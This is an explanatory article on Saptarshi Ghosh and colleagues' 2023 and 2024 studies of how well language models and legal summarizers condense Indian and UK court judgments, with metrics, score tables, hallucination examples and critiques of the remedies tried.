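# Saptarshi Ghosh's work on large language models and hallucination in legal summarization

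## What a judgment summary is and how researchers score one

Legal summarization is the task of turning a court judgment, often thousands of words long, into a short account of the facts, the reasoning and the result. Lawyers have traditionally written these summaries. In 2023 three computer scientists, Aniket Deroy and Saptarshi Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur and Kripabandhu Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research Kolkata, studied whether off-the-shelf language models could write them instead. They were mainly interested in large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind products such as ChatGPT, which follow written instructions. In *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023) concluded that the models were not yet ready. They found invented and contradictory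 statements in the machine summaries and recommended that a legal expert check them. A follow-up study in 2024 reached the same conclusion.

Saptarshi Ghosh is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at IIT Kharagpur. He works in AILaw-Lab, a group that builds software for summarizing judgments, translating legal texts and finding relevant statutes and precedents. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, which published the 2024 study, appointed him an Editor-in-Chief in 2026, according to AILaw-Lab's *Recent News*. He had been a section editor there since 2022.

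### Headnotes

A headnote is a summary printed above the text of a judgment so that readers can see which points of law the court dealt with and decide whether to read the rest. The publisher's editors usually write it, without the judges' involvement. In *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a copyright case that the Supreme Court of India decided in 2007, the publishers of the law report *Supreme Court Cases* described this work. According to the judgment's text on LatestLaws, one of them, Surendra Malik, prepared the headnotes, each of which had a short note of catchwords in bold followed by a longer note. The publishers said this took considerable skill, labour and expertise. They had reason to stress the labour because they were claiming copyright in their edited judgments, but their account is plausible given how long some judgments are.

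Lawyers want summaries because common-law courts, including those in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, follow earlier decisions. Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues point out in *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022) that a lawyer preparing a case may have to go through hundreds of judgments to find the ones worth citing. Courts use summaries too, and the UK Supreme Court publishes an official press summary alongside most of its judgments.

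### Copying sentences or writing new ones

Software can produce a summary in two ways. Suppose an (invented) judgment consists of two sentences:

> The High Court dismissed Ram Lal's appeal on 4 March 1961. It ordered him to pay the State of Bihar Rs 500 in costs.

Extractive summarization builds the summary from sentences copied out of the source document. The program ranks the sentences by importance and takes the best ones until it reaches a length limit. Here it might keep the first sentence, word for word, and drop the second. Abstractive summarization writes new sentences, for example: "Ram Lal lost in the High Court in 1961 and had to pay Rs 500." That gets both facts into fewer words, and it reads better than a string of copied sentences usually does. (Had the extractive program picked the second sentence, its summary would have begun with an "It" that refers to nothing.)

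New sentences can introduce new kinds of errors. If the summary puts the costs at Rs 5,000, that is a hallucination, meaning content that the source judgment does not support. Inconsistency is the wider term and covers any conflict between a summary and its source, including real names in the wrong roles. "The High Court dismissed the State of Bihar's appeal and ordered it to pay Ram Lal Rs 500" contains no invented name or number, but it swaps the parties' roles. One ChatGPT summary that Deroy and colleagues examined made this kind of mistake, presenting the appellants' lawyers as the appellants.

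### The IN-Abs judgments

To test a summarizer, researchers need judgments that already have summaries written by experts. For Indian law they usually use IN-Abs, which Shukla and colleagues released in 2022; both Ghoshes were among the seven authors. It holds 7,130 judgments of the Supreme Court of India with their headnotes, all from the website of the Legal Information Institute of India, a free, non-profit database. The team randomly chose 100 pairs for testing and left the rest for training. Deroy and colleagues found that the test judgments average about 4,783 words and their headnotes about 932, so a summarizer has to cut the text to roughly a fifth of its length.

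An IN-Abs headnote is typically longer than the average article in CNN/DM, a widely used collection of news stories. Those articles average 781 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their summaries average 56. Many of the models that Shukla and colleagues tried could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the researchers used chunking, which means cutting the judgment into pieces, summarizing each separately and joining the results.

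Researchers use the headnote as the reference summary, the expert-written text against which they compare the machine's. Shukla and colleagues consulted a law professor and two recent law graduates, who were not very satisfied with the IN-Abs headnotes. The three wanted a summary to represent every part of a judgment, including the facts, arguments, precedents and final ruling. A machine summary that departs from the headnote could therefore be more useful to a lawyer, but the departure would lower its standard scores.

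### Comparing a summary with the headnote

The best-known of those scores belong to a family called ROUGE, which measures the overlap of words between a machine summary and the reference summary. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words:

- Precision = matching pairs ÷ pairs in the machine summary
- Recall = matching pairs ÷ pairs in the reference summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

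Precision falls when the machine summary contains wording that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the machine summary omits wording from the reference. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

If the reference is "the court dismissed the appeal with costs", its seven words form six pairs: *the court*, *court dismissed*, *dismissed the*, *the appeal*, *appeal with* and *with costs*. A machine's summary, "the court allowed the appeal", has four pairs, two of which (*the court* and *the appeal*) are in the reference. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, recall is 2/6, or 0.33, and F1 is 0.40.

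That summary gets the result of the case backwards. A correct summary, "the judges rejected the appeal and awarded costs", has only one matching pair out of seven, *the appeal*. Its precision is 1/7, its recall is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.15, well under half the wrong summary's score. I chose these sentences to make the point, and such accidents partly even out over 900 words, but nothing in the formula depends on meaning.

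ROUGE-L, a related score, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For "the court allowed the appeal", that sequence is *the court the appeal*, which has four words and gives a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/7. Deroy and colleagues also reported METEOR and BLEU, two overlap scores from machine translation research.

Shukla and colleagues tested how well such scores match lawyers' opinions. Their best extractive and best abstractive methods had similar ROUGE scores. Three law experts then rated 35 summaries, produced by seven programs from five judgments, on a scale from 0 to 5. DSDR, an extractive method that needs no training examples, got the highest overall rating, an average of 3.9. BART-MCS, an abstractive model that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on the Indian judgments, got 2.8. But BART-MCS had the higher ROUGE-L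 score across the 100 test judgments, 0.330 compared with 0.270 for DSDR. The experts found the abstractive summaries less organized and often noticed incomplete sentences in them.

The correlation between the experts' overall marks and the ROUGE scores was between 0.13 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The team calculated each program's correlation from only five judgments and then averaged the results, so the exact values are unreliable. The experts did not agree closely with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.525. Still, these figures give little support for using ROUGE as a substitute for a lawyer's opinion.

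Part of the mismatch probably comes from the reference summaries. An extractive summary can have the right content but share few words with a headnote that an editor wrote from scratch, so word overlap understates its quality. *AugAbEx* (2025), a paper on legal summarization, also raises this problem. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on 7,030 headnotes has an advantage because it has had many chances to learn their phrasing.

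### Comparing a summary with the judgment

The overlap scores don't use the judgment itself. To look for hallucinations, researchers have to compare the summary with the judgment, and Deroy and colleagues did this with three scores, each ranging from 0 to 1.

SummaC relies on a second model, trained for what the field calls natural language inference: given two sentences, it estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first. The procedure goes like this:

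1. Split the judgment and the summary into sentences.
2. For each summary sentence, have the model estimate how well it follows from the sentences of the judgment.
3. Combine the results for all the summary sentences into one score.

With the Ram Lal judgment, "Ram Lal lost the appeal" might get 0.95, because it follows from the first sentence of the source. "The court sent Ram Lal to prison" follows from neither sentence of the source and might get 0.05. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, which gives 0.50. A human checker can also use the individual scores to start with the lowest-scoring sentences.

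In their 2022 study, Shukla and colleagues concluded that SummaC was unreliable for legal documents and left it out of their results. They had run it on expert-written headnotes, which should have scored close to 1, but the average for IN-Abs was 0.485. They suspected that the inference model lacked legal examples to train on. I think another cause may be that one sentence of a headnote can condense a page of reasoning, so no single sentence of the judgment implies it. Deroy and colleagues still used SummaC the following year. Their scores can help compare models, although a model that sticks closely to the source's wording will tend to score higher, but they don't measure what share of a summary is true.

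The other two scores are simpler. NEPrec is the share of the names in a summary (people, organizations and so on) that also appear in the source, and NumPrec is the same share for numbers, which in a judgment include dates, section numbers, sums of money and prison terms. For NumPrec, a program lists the numbers in the summary, looks for each one in the judgment and divides the number found by the total. Take this summary of the Ram Lal case:

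> On 4 March 1961 the High Court dismissed Ram Lal's appeal and ordered costs of Rs 5,000.

The summary contains three numbers: 4, 1961 and 5,000. The judgment has the first two but gives the costs as 500, so NumPrec is 2/3, or 0.67. Both names, the High Court and Ram Lal, are in the judgment, so NEPrec is 1.0.

These scores miss some errors. If the summary left out the costs altogether, NumPrec would rise to 1.0, because precision scores don't penalize omissions. The sentence in which the State of Bihar loses the appeal would get 1.0 on both. NEPrec can also register faults that aren't in the summary. The software has to recognize a name before it can look for it, and Deroy and colleagues warn that this is hard in Indian legal documents, so some of the faults may be recognition errors.

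Extractive summaries score 1.0 on all three measures "by definition", as Deroy and colleagues put it. Every sentence in such a summary is copied from the judgment, so it follows from the judgment, and its names and numbers all appear there too. For that reason, they did not calculate these scores for the extractive methods. A program that picked sentences from the judgment at random would also score 1.0.

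A sentence can appear in a judgment and still be false. Judges set out the losing side's case before they reject it, and they repeat findings of lower courts that they are about to overturn. A tax judgment might say, "The sale took place outside the State and no tax is due. That was the dealer's argument, and it fails." An extractive program that copied the first sentence and skipped the second would produce a summary with perfect consistency scores, but a lawyer who relied on it would wrongly tell the client not to pay.

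## The 2023 test on Indian Supreme Court judgments

Deroy and colleagues presented their study in Braga, Portugal, in June 2023 at LegalAIIA, a workshop on AI assistance for legal professionals. They ran eleven summarizers on the 100 IN-Abs test judgments, scored the results against both the headnotes and the judgments, and then read summaries to look for mistakes. As far as they knew, nobody had studied hallucination in legal summaries before.

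### The eleven summarizers

Four of the eleven came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (davinci for short) and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Neither had special training in law. The team tried two prompts on each model. One was "Tl;Dr" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which both models treated as a request for a summary, and the other was "Summarize the document in XX words", with a target length in place of XX. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down in October 2026.

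Another four were abstractive models built for legal text. In *PEGASUS for legal document summarization*, the developer nsi319 reports that LegPegasus was trained on more than 2,700 litigation releases and complaints about civil suits brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. LegLED was trained on the same documents. The team tested both models as they were, and also tested LegPegasus-IN and LegLED-IN, the versions fine-tuned on the IN-Abs training set.

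The last three models were extractive. CaseSummarizer ranks sentences by how distinctive their words are, then adjusts the ranking for names, dates and closeness to a section heading. It needs no training examples, while BertSum and SummaRunner learn from the same training set to label each sentence as worth including or not. The team chose these three because they had done well on IN-Abs in its earlier work.

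### Chunks of 1,024 words

The two OpenAI models could handle up to 4,096 tokens at a time, counting both the prompt and the answer. That is about 3,000 words, too few for an average test judgment, so the team split the judgments into chunks of at most 1,024 words. The team also tried 2,048-word chunks on some of the judgments. ChatGPT did slightly better with the smaller chunks on every measure, while davinci's results were mixed.

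Each chunk also needed a target length. The team set it so that every chunk would shrink by the same proportion as the whole judgment does in its headnote:

> target length = (words in headnote ÷ words in judgment) × 1,024

For an average judgment, that is 932 ÷ 4,783 × 1,024, or about 200 words per chunk. The judgment would make four full chunks and one of 687 words.

This rule gives a page of procedural history as much space as a page of the court's reasoning. Deroy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that there is no simple way to know in advance which chunks matter most. The rule also depends on the length of the headnote, which a lawyer with a new judgment wouldn't have.

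Deroy and colleagues may have made a more basic mistake in setting the summary length. They entered the target length in a setting named "max tokens", which they describe as the maximum number of words in the summary. OpenAI defines it as a maximum number of tokens, and its *What are tokens and how to count them?* estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 words. A cap of 200 would therefore stop a model after about 150 words, even in the middle of a sentence and even if the prompt had asked for 200 words. OpenAI's *Completions* distinguishes between outputs that reach a natural end and outputs that stop because they have reached the maximum. One of OpenAI's own examples pairs a request for a summary of about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens, which leaves some room.

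If the team didn't convert words into tokens, the cap could have cut outputs short and caused some of the broken sentences in the summaries. This is an inference, but it fits the errors. Deroy and colleagues found sentences running into one another in most of the summaries, from almost all the models, mostly where two chunks met. One ChatGPT summary breaks off after "sections 4 and 5 of the", just before the name of the Act, and continues with "The case involves allegations of contempt of court". The second sentence looks like the start of the next chunk's summary.

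The ROUGE scores allow a rough check on summary length. Precision and recall count the same matches, so recall divided by precision gives the length of the machine summary relative to the headnote. With the prompt that specified a length, the published averages give ratios of 0.82 for davinci and 0.88 for ChatGPT, so their summaries were shorter than the rule intended. But the ratio is 0.97 for LegLED-IN, for which the team lists the same formula, so the cap can't have shortened every model's output to the same degree.

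The difference between words and tokens may also have caused problems with the input. LegPegasus accepts only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, but a full chunk had 1,024 words. nsi319's sample code discards anything over the limit, so if the team kept that setting, the model never received the last quarter of each full chunk. The team also split the judgments for LegLED, although that model accepts up to 16,384 tokens according to its GitHub page, *Legal Summarizer*, more than twice what an average judgment needs.

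### How the summaries scored

These are the averages over the 100 test judgments:

| Summarizer | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | SummaC | NEPrec | NumPrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Tl;Dr" | 0.173 | 0.215 | 0.572 | 0.861 | 0.950 |
| ChatGPT, length in prompt | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.576 | 0.917 | 0.961 |
| davinci, "Tl;Dr" | 0.157 | 0.190 | 0.608 | 0.833 | 0.912 |
| davinci, length in prompt | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.636 | 0.896 | 0.932 |
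| LegPegasus | 0.134 | 0.172 | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.948 |
| LegPegasus-IN | 0.252 | 0.270 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.995 |
| LegLED | 0.109 | 0.148 | 0.656 | 0.720 | 0.819 |
| LegLED-IN | 0.255 | 0.271 | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.977 |
| CaseSummarizer | 0.238 | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| BertSum | 0.231 | 0.208 | – | – | – |
| SummaRunner | 0.218 | 0.189 | – | – | – |

LegLED-IN had the highest ROUGE-2 F1, at 0.255, followed by LegPegasus-IN. The extractive CaseSummarizer scored 0.238, the better davinci variant 0.195, and the better ChatGPT variant 0.182. All six abstractive systems without fine-tuning on Indian data scored below all three extractive methods. Short outputs can't fully explain the LLMs' low scores, because their ROUGE-2 precision was also below CaseSummarizer's.

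The team used a t-test to check whether the abstractive models' leads could be due to chance, comparing the best abstractive model or LLM with the best extractive method on each measure. Only the gains on ROUGE-L were statistically significant; LegLED-IN's lead of 0.017 on ROUGE-2 was not.

According to the paper's abstract, abstractive models "generally achieve slightly higher scores" than extractive ones. That claim is based mainly on the two models fine-tuned on Indian data, but the question in the paper's title is about models that people can use off the shelf. A user without thousands of Indian judgments and headnotes for training would have matched the headnotes' wording more closely with CaseSummarizer than with ChatGPT, as measured by ROUGE-2.

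On SummaC, the LLMs scored between 0.57 and 0.64, and LegLED-IN scored 0.855. Deroy and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLMs' summaries were less consistent with the judgments. Part of the gap may come from copying, which SummaC tends to reward. One LegPegasus-IN summary copies the words "There is no circumstance which would justify a conclusion that" and the broken-off sentence before them verbatim from the judgment. Every model in the table also scored above the 0.485 that Shukla and colleagues had measured for the headnotes. Taken literally, that would make ChatGPT more faithful to the judgments than the law reports' editors, which is hard to believe.

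The models rank differently on names and numbers. ChatGPT, with the length in the prompt, had the highest NEPrec, 0.917, while LegLED-IN scored 0.828. About 4% of the numbers in those ChatGPT summaries had no match in the judgment, compared with nearly 20% for LegLED.

### Four errors

In 1963 Mahabir was on trial before a village court in Deoria district, Uttar Pradesh. On 20 December he persuaded the Allahabad High Court to halt the proceedings, but the village court carried on and fined him five days later. The High Court then found the village court's five members guilty of contempt and fined them Rs 1,000 each. They appealed to the Supreme Court, where Justice Sikri (1968), in *Bunna Prasad And Ors vs The State Of U.P. & Anr*, found no good evidence that they had known about the order and set aside the High Court's judgment.

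In ChatGPT's summary, the people guilty of contempt are the appellants, "consisting of R Chari, M K Ramamurthi, Vineet Kumar, and Shyamala Pappu". Those four were the appellants' lawyers. It is easy to guess how the mistake came about. The judgment opens with a line that gives the lawyers' names followed by "for the appellants", and it never lists the five appellants together. (There are also only four names for five appellants, which a careful reader might notice.)

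NEPrec misses this error because all four names in the sentence appear in the judgment. Provided the software ignores a few missing full stops, the sentence scores 4/4, or 1.0, the same as it would have with the right names. The summary came from the ChatGPT variant with the highest NEPrec in the test. Deroy and colleagues consider such errors very difficult to detect automatically, and this one is serious for a lawyer because it presents four advocates as convicted offenders. Chunking adds another danger in a case like this, because the High Court's finding of guilt is in the first paragraph of the judgment and the Supreme Court's reversal is in the last, so the model had to summarize them separately.

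In LegLED's summary of the same case, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York entered a final judgment on 20 December 1963, finding a judicial officer guilty of contempt. That was actually the date of the High Court's order in Allahabad. The summary also included violations of American securities laws from 1933 and 1934. Deroy and colleagues attributed these errors to the model's training on US documents, and they saw no American courts or statutes in the summaries by LegLED-IN or the LLMs.

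Unfamiliar Indian material probably wasn't the only cause, because sample summaries of American cases from both US-trained models also contained fabrications. The sample on LegPegasus's page summarizes an SEC complaint against AT&T about selective disclosure of information to analysts, but it adds violations of antifraud provisions that aren't in the source text. The sample on LegLED's page has a worse error. The SEC is still seeking penalties from a broker-dealer in the source, but the summary describes the firm as having agreed to settle and pay $1 million.

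The other two errors come from a tax dispute between the Bombay authorities and Daulatram Rameshwarlal, a firm that sold cotton and castor oil for export. LegLED dated the judgment 27 September 2019 and again placed it in New York. Deroy and colleagues date the case to 1961, which is the year of the law report. The official text in the Supreme Court Reports, *B. K. Wadeyar v. M/S. Daulatram Rameshwarlal* (1961), dates the judgment to 27 September 1960. NumPrec detects the error in LegLED's date, scoring it 1/2 because the judgment contains the number 27 but not 2019. LegPegasus got the date right in its summary of the same case.

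LegPegasus's own error in this case is harder to spot. The firm had sold its goods "free on board", which means the seller's duties extend to loading them onto the ship. In *B. K. Wadeyar vs M/S. Daulatram Rameshwarlal*, Das Gupta (1961) explained for the court that the buyer in such a contract ordinarily has to obtain the export licence. In an earlier case, the English Court of Appeal had put the duty on the sellers because of that case's special facts, and the House of Lords had agreed. LegPegasus's summary omits the special facts. It says the Court of Appeal held that the duty is the buyer's, but the next sentence says the same court held that it was the sellers', so an exporter's lawyer couldn't tell who needs the licence.

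Most of the wording in those two sentences comes from the judgment. They contain no numbers, and both courts they name appear in the judgment, so neither NEPrec nor NumPrec would detect a problem. The contradiction is visible only when the two sentences are read together. SummaC might miss it too, because it checks each sentence of a summary separately, and each of these resembles something in the judgment.

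### How common the errors were

Deroy and colleagues published 16 examples of errors, taken from the summaries of three judgments. Only four come from the LLMs: two are broken sentences, one is a davinci summary that treats Deoria as the name of a language, and one is the mix-up over the lawyers. None of the four contains an invented name or number. Most of the plain inventions are LegLED's, although LegPegasus also turned the firm's name into a non-existent person, "Daulatram Rameshwarlal J.M.". The evidence of hallucination in the narrow sense is therefore much stronger for the US-trained legal models than for ChatGPT or davinci, where it consists mainly of names and numbers that the software couldn't match.

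The team didn't count how often errors occurred. To find examples, it looked at sentences with low SummaC scores and at sentences with names or numbers that had no match in the judgment. This saves a lot of reading, but flagged sentences are more likely to be wrong than the rest, so the share of errors among them would overstate the problem. The method also misses errors in unflagged sentences. To estimate an error rate, lawyers would have to check every sentence of randomly chosen summaries against the judgments. Without such an estimate, a law firm considering ChatGPT in 2023 couldn't have known whether to expect a mistake like the one about the lawyers in every second summary or in one in a hundred.

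## The 2024 study of ways to reduce errors

In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, which appeared in July 2024, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh extended the test to two more collections of documents and tried three ways of reducing the errors. They also had law students rate the summaries, which the 2023 study had not done.

### More documents and larger models

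One of the new collections, UK-Abs, holds 793 judgments of the UK Supreme Court, with the court's press summaries as references. The team used 693 for training and 100 for testing. The test judgments average 14,476 words, about three times the Indian average, and their press summaries average 1,095 words, about a thirteenth of the judgments' length. The other collection, GovReport, consists of reports written for the US Congress. The team used 100 of them for testing.

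The team also added three LLMs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could process a whole judgment at once. Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had the same 4,096-token limit as davinci and the original ChatGPT. The third was a version of ChatGPT with a 16,384-token limit. The team gave it chunks of up to 8,192 words, so almost every Indian test judgment fit in a single chunk.

On the Indian judgments, all three still scored below the extractive CaseSummarizer, which had a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.238, compared with 0.195 for davinci, 0.174 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.162 for Llama 2. GPT-4 Turbo scored low partly because its summaries were short, which lowered its recall.

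On the UK judgments, davinci scored highest, at 0.187 compared with 0.168 for CaseSummarizer. That lead was not statistically significant, but its lead on ROUGE-L (0.213 to 0.169) was. ChatGPT also beat CaseSummarizer on the government reports. Deroy and colleagues had expected this because CaseSummarizer was designed for court judgments.

On the Indian judgments, all five extractive methods had a higher ROUGE-2 F1 than every model without Indian training data. The abstract's claim that abstractive models and LLMs "generally perform better" than extractive methods on the traditional scores therefore needs qualification.

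### New errors from ChatGPT and davinci

None of the LLM errors published in 2023 involved an invented name or number. The 2024 examples include several, two of them in ChatGPT's summary of a criminal case about a flat in Bombay.

W.H. King, a tenant, planned to go to Britain for medical treatment and arranged for another man to take over his flat. According to LawFoyer's *W.H. King vs. Republic of India and Another*, the prosecution alleged that King demanded Rs 29,500 as "pugree", a payment for giving up the premises, and the police set up a sting to catch him taking it. A magistrate convicted him under section 19(2) of Bombay's rent-control Act, sentenced him to a day's imprisonment and fined him Rs 30,000. The Supreme Court of India reversed the conviction because the Act made it an offence to take money for relinquishing a tenancy, which means surrendering it to the landlord, and King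 had transferred his to someone else.

In ChatGPT's summary, the magistrate convicts King under section 387 of the Indian Penal Code. The judgment doesn't mention that section, and the case concerned a rent-control offence. Section 387 covers people who put someone in fear of death or grievous hurt in order to commit extortion, and the maximum sentence is seven years, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 387 in The Indian Penal Code, 1860*. The summary also included two invented sums of money, Rs 26,500 and Rs 27,000.

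Davinci made a subtler mistake with a UK judgment about the Serious Organised Crime Agency. Its summary said the agency was trying to recover £4.5m from a woman. The judgment has no such sum, but it mentions "US $2.5m" and, in a settlement deed, "Clause 4.5". Deroy and colleagues think the model combined the two. NumPrec may well miss this error, because if the software reads "£4.5m" as 4.5, it will find a match in the clause number.

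The team found inconsistencies or hallucinations in almost all the summaries it checked by hand. It picked out suspicious sentences the same way as in 2023. It didn't report how many summaries it checked or how many of the errors were serious, so a lawyer can tell that errors of some kind were common, but not how often a summary had one as serious as the section 387 conviction.

### Fine-tuning on local judgments

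The first remedy was to fine-tune LegPegasus and LegLED, the two models trained on American documents, on judgments from the court whose cases they would summarize. The Indian results were essentially the same as in 2023. With fine-tuning, LegLED's SummaC score rose from 0.656 to 0.855 and its ROUGE-2 F1 score from 0.108 to 0.255.

The UK test had only 693 training pairs instead of 7,030, but fine-tuning still raised LegLED's SummaC from 0.628 to 0.835 and its NumPrec from 0.914 to 0.989. The fine-tuned model's summaries also no longer contained the American courts and statutes that LegLED had added to summaries of UK judgments. A court with a few hundred summarized judgments could apparently get much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

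Names improved less. LegPegasus had the same NEPrec on UK judgments before and after fine-tuning, 0.907, and about 17% of the names in LegLED-IN's summaries still had no match in the Indian judgments. Deroy and colleagues did not fine-tune the LLMs, which they considered too difficult or expensive, and tried two cheaper remedies instead. This is how ChatGPT did with each of them on the Indian judgments:

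| Version of ChatGPT | SummaC | NEPrec | NumPrec | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, length in prompt | 0.573 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.186 |
| Told not to hallucinate | 0.600 | 0.917 | 0.979 | 0.128 |
| Unmatched names and numbers replaced | 0.605 | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.192 |

### Telling the model not to hallucinate

The second remedy was an extra instruction: "Do not have hallucinations and inconsistencies in your summary." The team also told the models to write complete sentences. All three consistency scores went up, but ROUGE-2 F1 fell by almost a third.

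Deroy and colleagues read some of the summaries to find out why and saw that they contained less key information. The average number of names per summary fell from 16.5 to 13.9. Based roughly on the NEPrec scores, the number of names that matched the judgment fell from about 14.9 to 12.7, and the number that didn't fell from about 1.6 to 1.2, so most of the lost names were ones that matched.

Even the gain in consistency is doubtful. The 2023 paper reported a NEPrec of 0.917 for what appears to be the original set-up, the same score that the 2024 study reported with the extra instruction. The two papers' figures for the original set-up therefore differ by as much as the supposed improvement.

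Another problem is that the prompts being compared may differ in more than the anti-hallucination instruction. The only anti-hallucination prompt for ChatGPT that the paper gives in full begins "Your task is to summarize the following document", whereas the original prompt in the table was the shorter "Summarize the document in XX words". The team also tested the longer wording without the instruction, which got a SummaC of 0.608 on the Indian judgments. If the team used the longer wording in the anti-hallucination test, the instruction lowered SummaC slightly, from 0.608 to 0.600, though NEPrec still rose from 0.886 to 0.917.

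The UK results are inconclusive. All eight overlap scores printed for the instructed ChatGPT on UK judgments match those of a davinci variant on Indian judgments to three decimal places, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

Another set-up, which the team did not count among its remedies, raised SummaC more. CaseSummarizer first picked out up to 1,500 words of the judgment, and ChatGPT then rewrote them as a summary. This gave a SummaC score of 0.635 on the Indian judgments, but it also lowered ROUGE-2 F1 to 0.144.

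### Replacing unmatched names and numbers

The third remedy leaves the model alone and edits its summary afterwards:

1. List all the names and numbers in the judgment.
2. List all the names and numbers in the summary.
3. Pick out those in the summary that aren't in the judgment.
4. Convert each of these, and each item from the judgment, into an embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model (here BERT, an older one) represents a piece of text.
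5. Compare the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction.
6. Replace each unmatched item with the most similar item from the judgment, using only numbers to replace numbers.

For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the comparison in step 5 is:

> similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

In davinci's summary of the King case, the accused first demanded Rs 30,000 for the flat and then came down to Rs 26,500, a figure that isn't in the judgment. The method replaced it with the correct figure, Rs 29,500. The judgment's closing lines, reproduced by Tax Management India, also mention this sum as the money "brought in by the police".

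ChatGPT's scores all rose, including ROUGE-2 F1, and Deroy and colleagues call the approach "quite effective". They acknowledge that it can't correct every error.

The higher NEPrec and NumPrec are weak evidence of fewer errors, though. The method replaces names that don't occur in the judgment with names that do, which would raise NEPrec even if every replacement were wrong. In principle both scores should have reached 1.0, but NEPrec reached only 0.929, so about 7% of the names still had no match, compared with 10% before. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the software recognized different names once the wording around them had changed.

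ROUGE is a more independent check because it compares the summary with the headnote, which is not used in the replacement. But ROUGE-2 F1 rose by only 0.006, and the two papers' figures for the original ChatGPT set-up differ by 0.004. ROUGE could also rise when the replacement name is wrong for the sentence, because a name from the judgment is more likely than an invented one to appear in the headnote.

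The method cannot determine which name is right because, as described, it compares names without considering the sentence around them. In another error, from a UK case in which two Moroccan women sued the embassies of Sudan and Libya, davinci described one of the women as Tunisian. The closest match for "Tunisian" might be "Moroccan", which would be correct, or "Libyan", which would wrongly have the woman suing her own country's embassy. The wrong match would be believable, and a check for unmatched names would no longer flag it.

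Such an error may leave a lawyer worse off than the original one. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a paper on detecting legal hallucinations, argues that errors about a document the model has been given are especially concerning in legal work, where even subtle deviations can change the analysis. It would be safer to highlight the unmatched name and leave the correction to a person.

The method also does not correct real names in the wrong roles, such as the lawyers whom ChatGPT presented as convicted offenders in 2023, because those names already match. It might not fix the section 387 error either. If it replaced 387 with the correct section number, 19, but left the name of the Act unchanged, King's conviction would be under section 19 of the Indian Penal Code, which is still wrong.

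One of the two corrections that the team published as successes fixed only part of the sentence. In the original sentence, a judge called Chandrasekhar A. Lama gave the final judgment on 1 February 2020. The method replaced the invented judge with the real one, "Aiyar, N. Chandrasekhara", surname first as in the heading of the judgment, but left the date unchanged. The Supreme Court of India's judgment in *W.H. King v. Republic of India and Another* is dated 1 February 1952, so the date in the corrected sentence is 68 years too late.

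(The source of that sentence is also uncertain. Deroy and colleagues attribute it to ChatGPT, but they attribute a nearly identical one, with the same invented judge, to LegLED. It seems unlikely that two unrelated models both came up with Chandrasekhar A. Lama, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

Two examples aren't enough to tell how often the replacements are right. The team could have estimated this by having someone check a random sample of them against the judgments, but it reported no such check.

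### The law students' ratings

Three senior students from the Rajiv Gandhi School of Intellectual Property Law rated summaries of 25 randomly chosen documents from each collection. For each document they read summaries by five models, without knowing which model had written which, and worked independently. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for informativeness, redundancy, factuality and coherence. Redundancy is the only one of the four on which a low score is good. These are the averages for the Indian judgments:

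| Summarizer | Factuality | Informativeness | Coherence | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 16k, 8,192-word chunks | 4.20 | 2.98 | 3.89 | 1.30 |
| LegLED-IN | 3.85 | 3.61 | 3.61 | 1.68 |
| CaseSummarizer | 3.64 | 3.54 | 3.52 | 1.74 |
| davinci, 1,024-word chunks | 3.49 | 3.46 | 3.48 | 1.60 |
| ChatGPT, 1,024-word chunks | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 1.66 |

The 16k version of ChatGPT came first on everything except informativeness, where it came last. LegLED-IN was the most informative and came second on factuality. This is some support for fine-tuning, but the students didn't rate the original LegLED for comparison. They also didn't rate any summaries from the other two remedies, so the only evidence for those is automatic scores and a few examples.

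Deroy and colleagues conclude that abstractive models and LLMs generally outperform extractive models in human evaluation as well. This is only partly true for the Indian judgments, where the extractive model CaseSummarizer scored higher on informativeness, factuality and coherence than both LLMs that worked in small chunks.

The team measured the students' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across all three collections, it was 0.65 for redundancy, 0.56 for coherence, 0.54 for informativeness and 0.42 for factuality. The low agreement on factuality is surprising because it is the one quality that a rater can check against the judgment. The students may have noticed different errors or disagreed about how serious they were. With agreement this low, small gaps such as the 0.03 between davinci and ChatGPT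 on factuality mean little, though the 0.74 gap between the two versions of ChatGPT is stronger evidence of a real difference.

The five summarizers rank in the same order by ROUGE-2 F1 as by informativeness rating, with LegLED-IN first and the 16k ChatGPT last. With only five summarizers, the match could be a coincidence. But the students rated the 16k ChatGPT highest on factuality, so a team that chose its model by ROUGE-2 would have rejected the one they found most accurate.

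### Whole judgments or chunks

Deroy and colleagues attribute the ratings to a trade-off. A model that summarizes each chunk separately can include more from every part of the judgment, but its summary may be repetitive and less coherent where two chunks meet. A model that processes the whole judgment at once avoids those problems but leaves more out.

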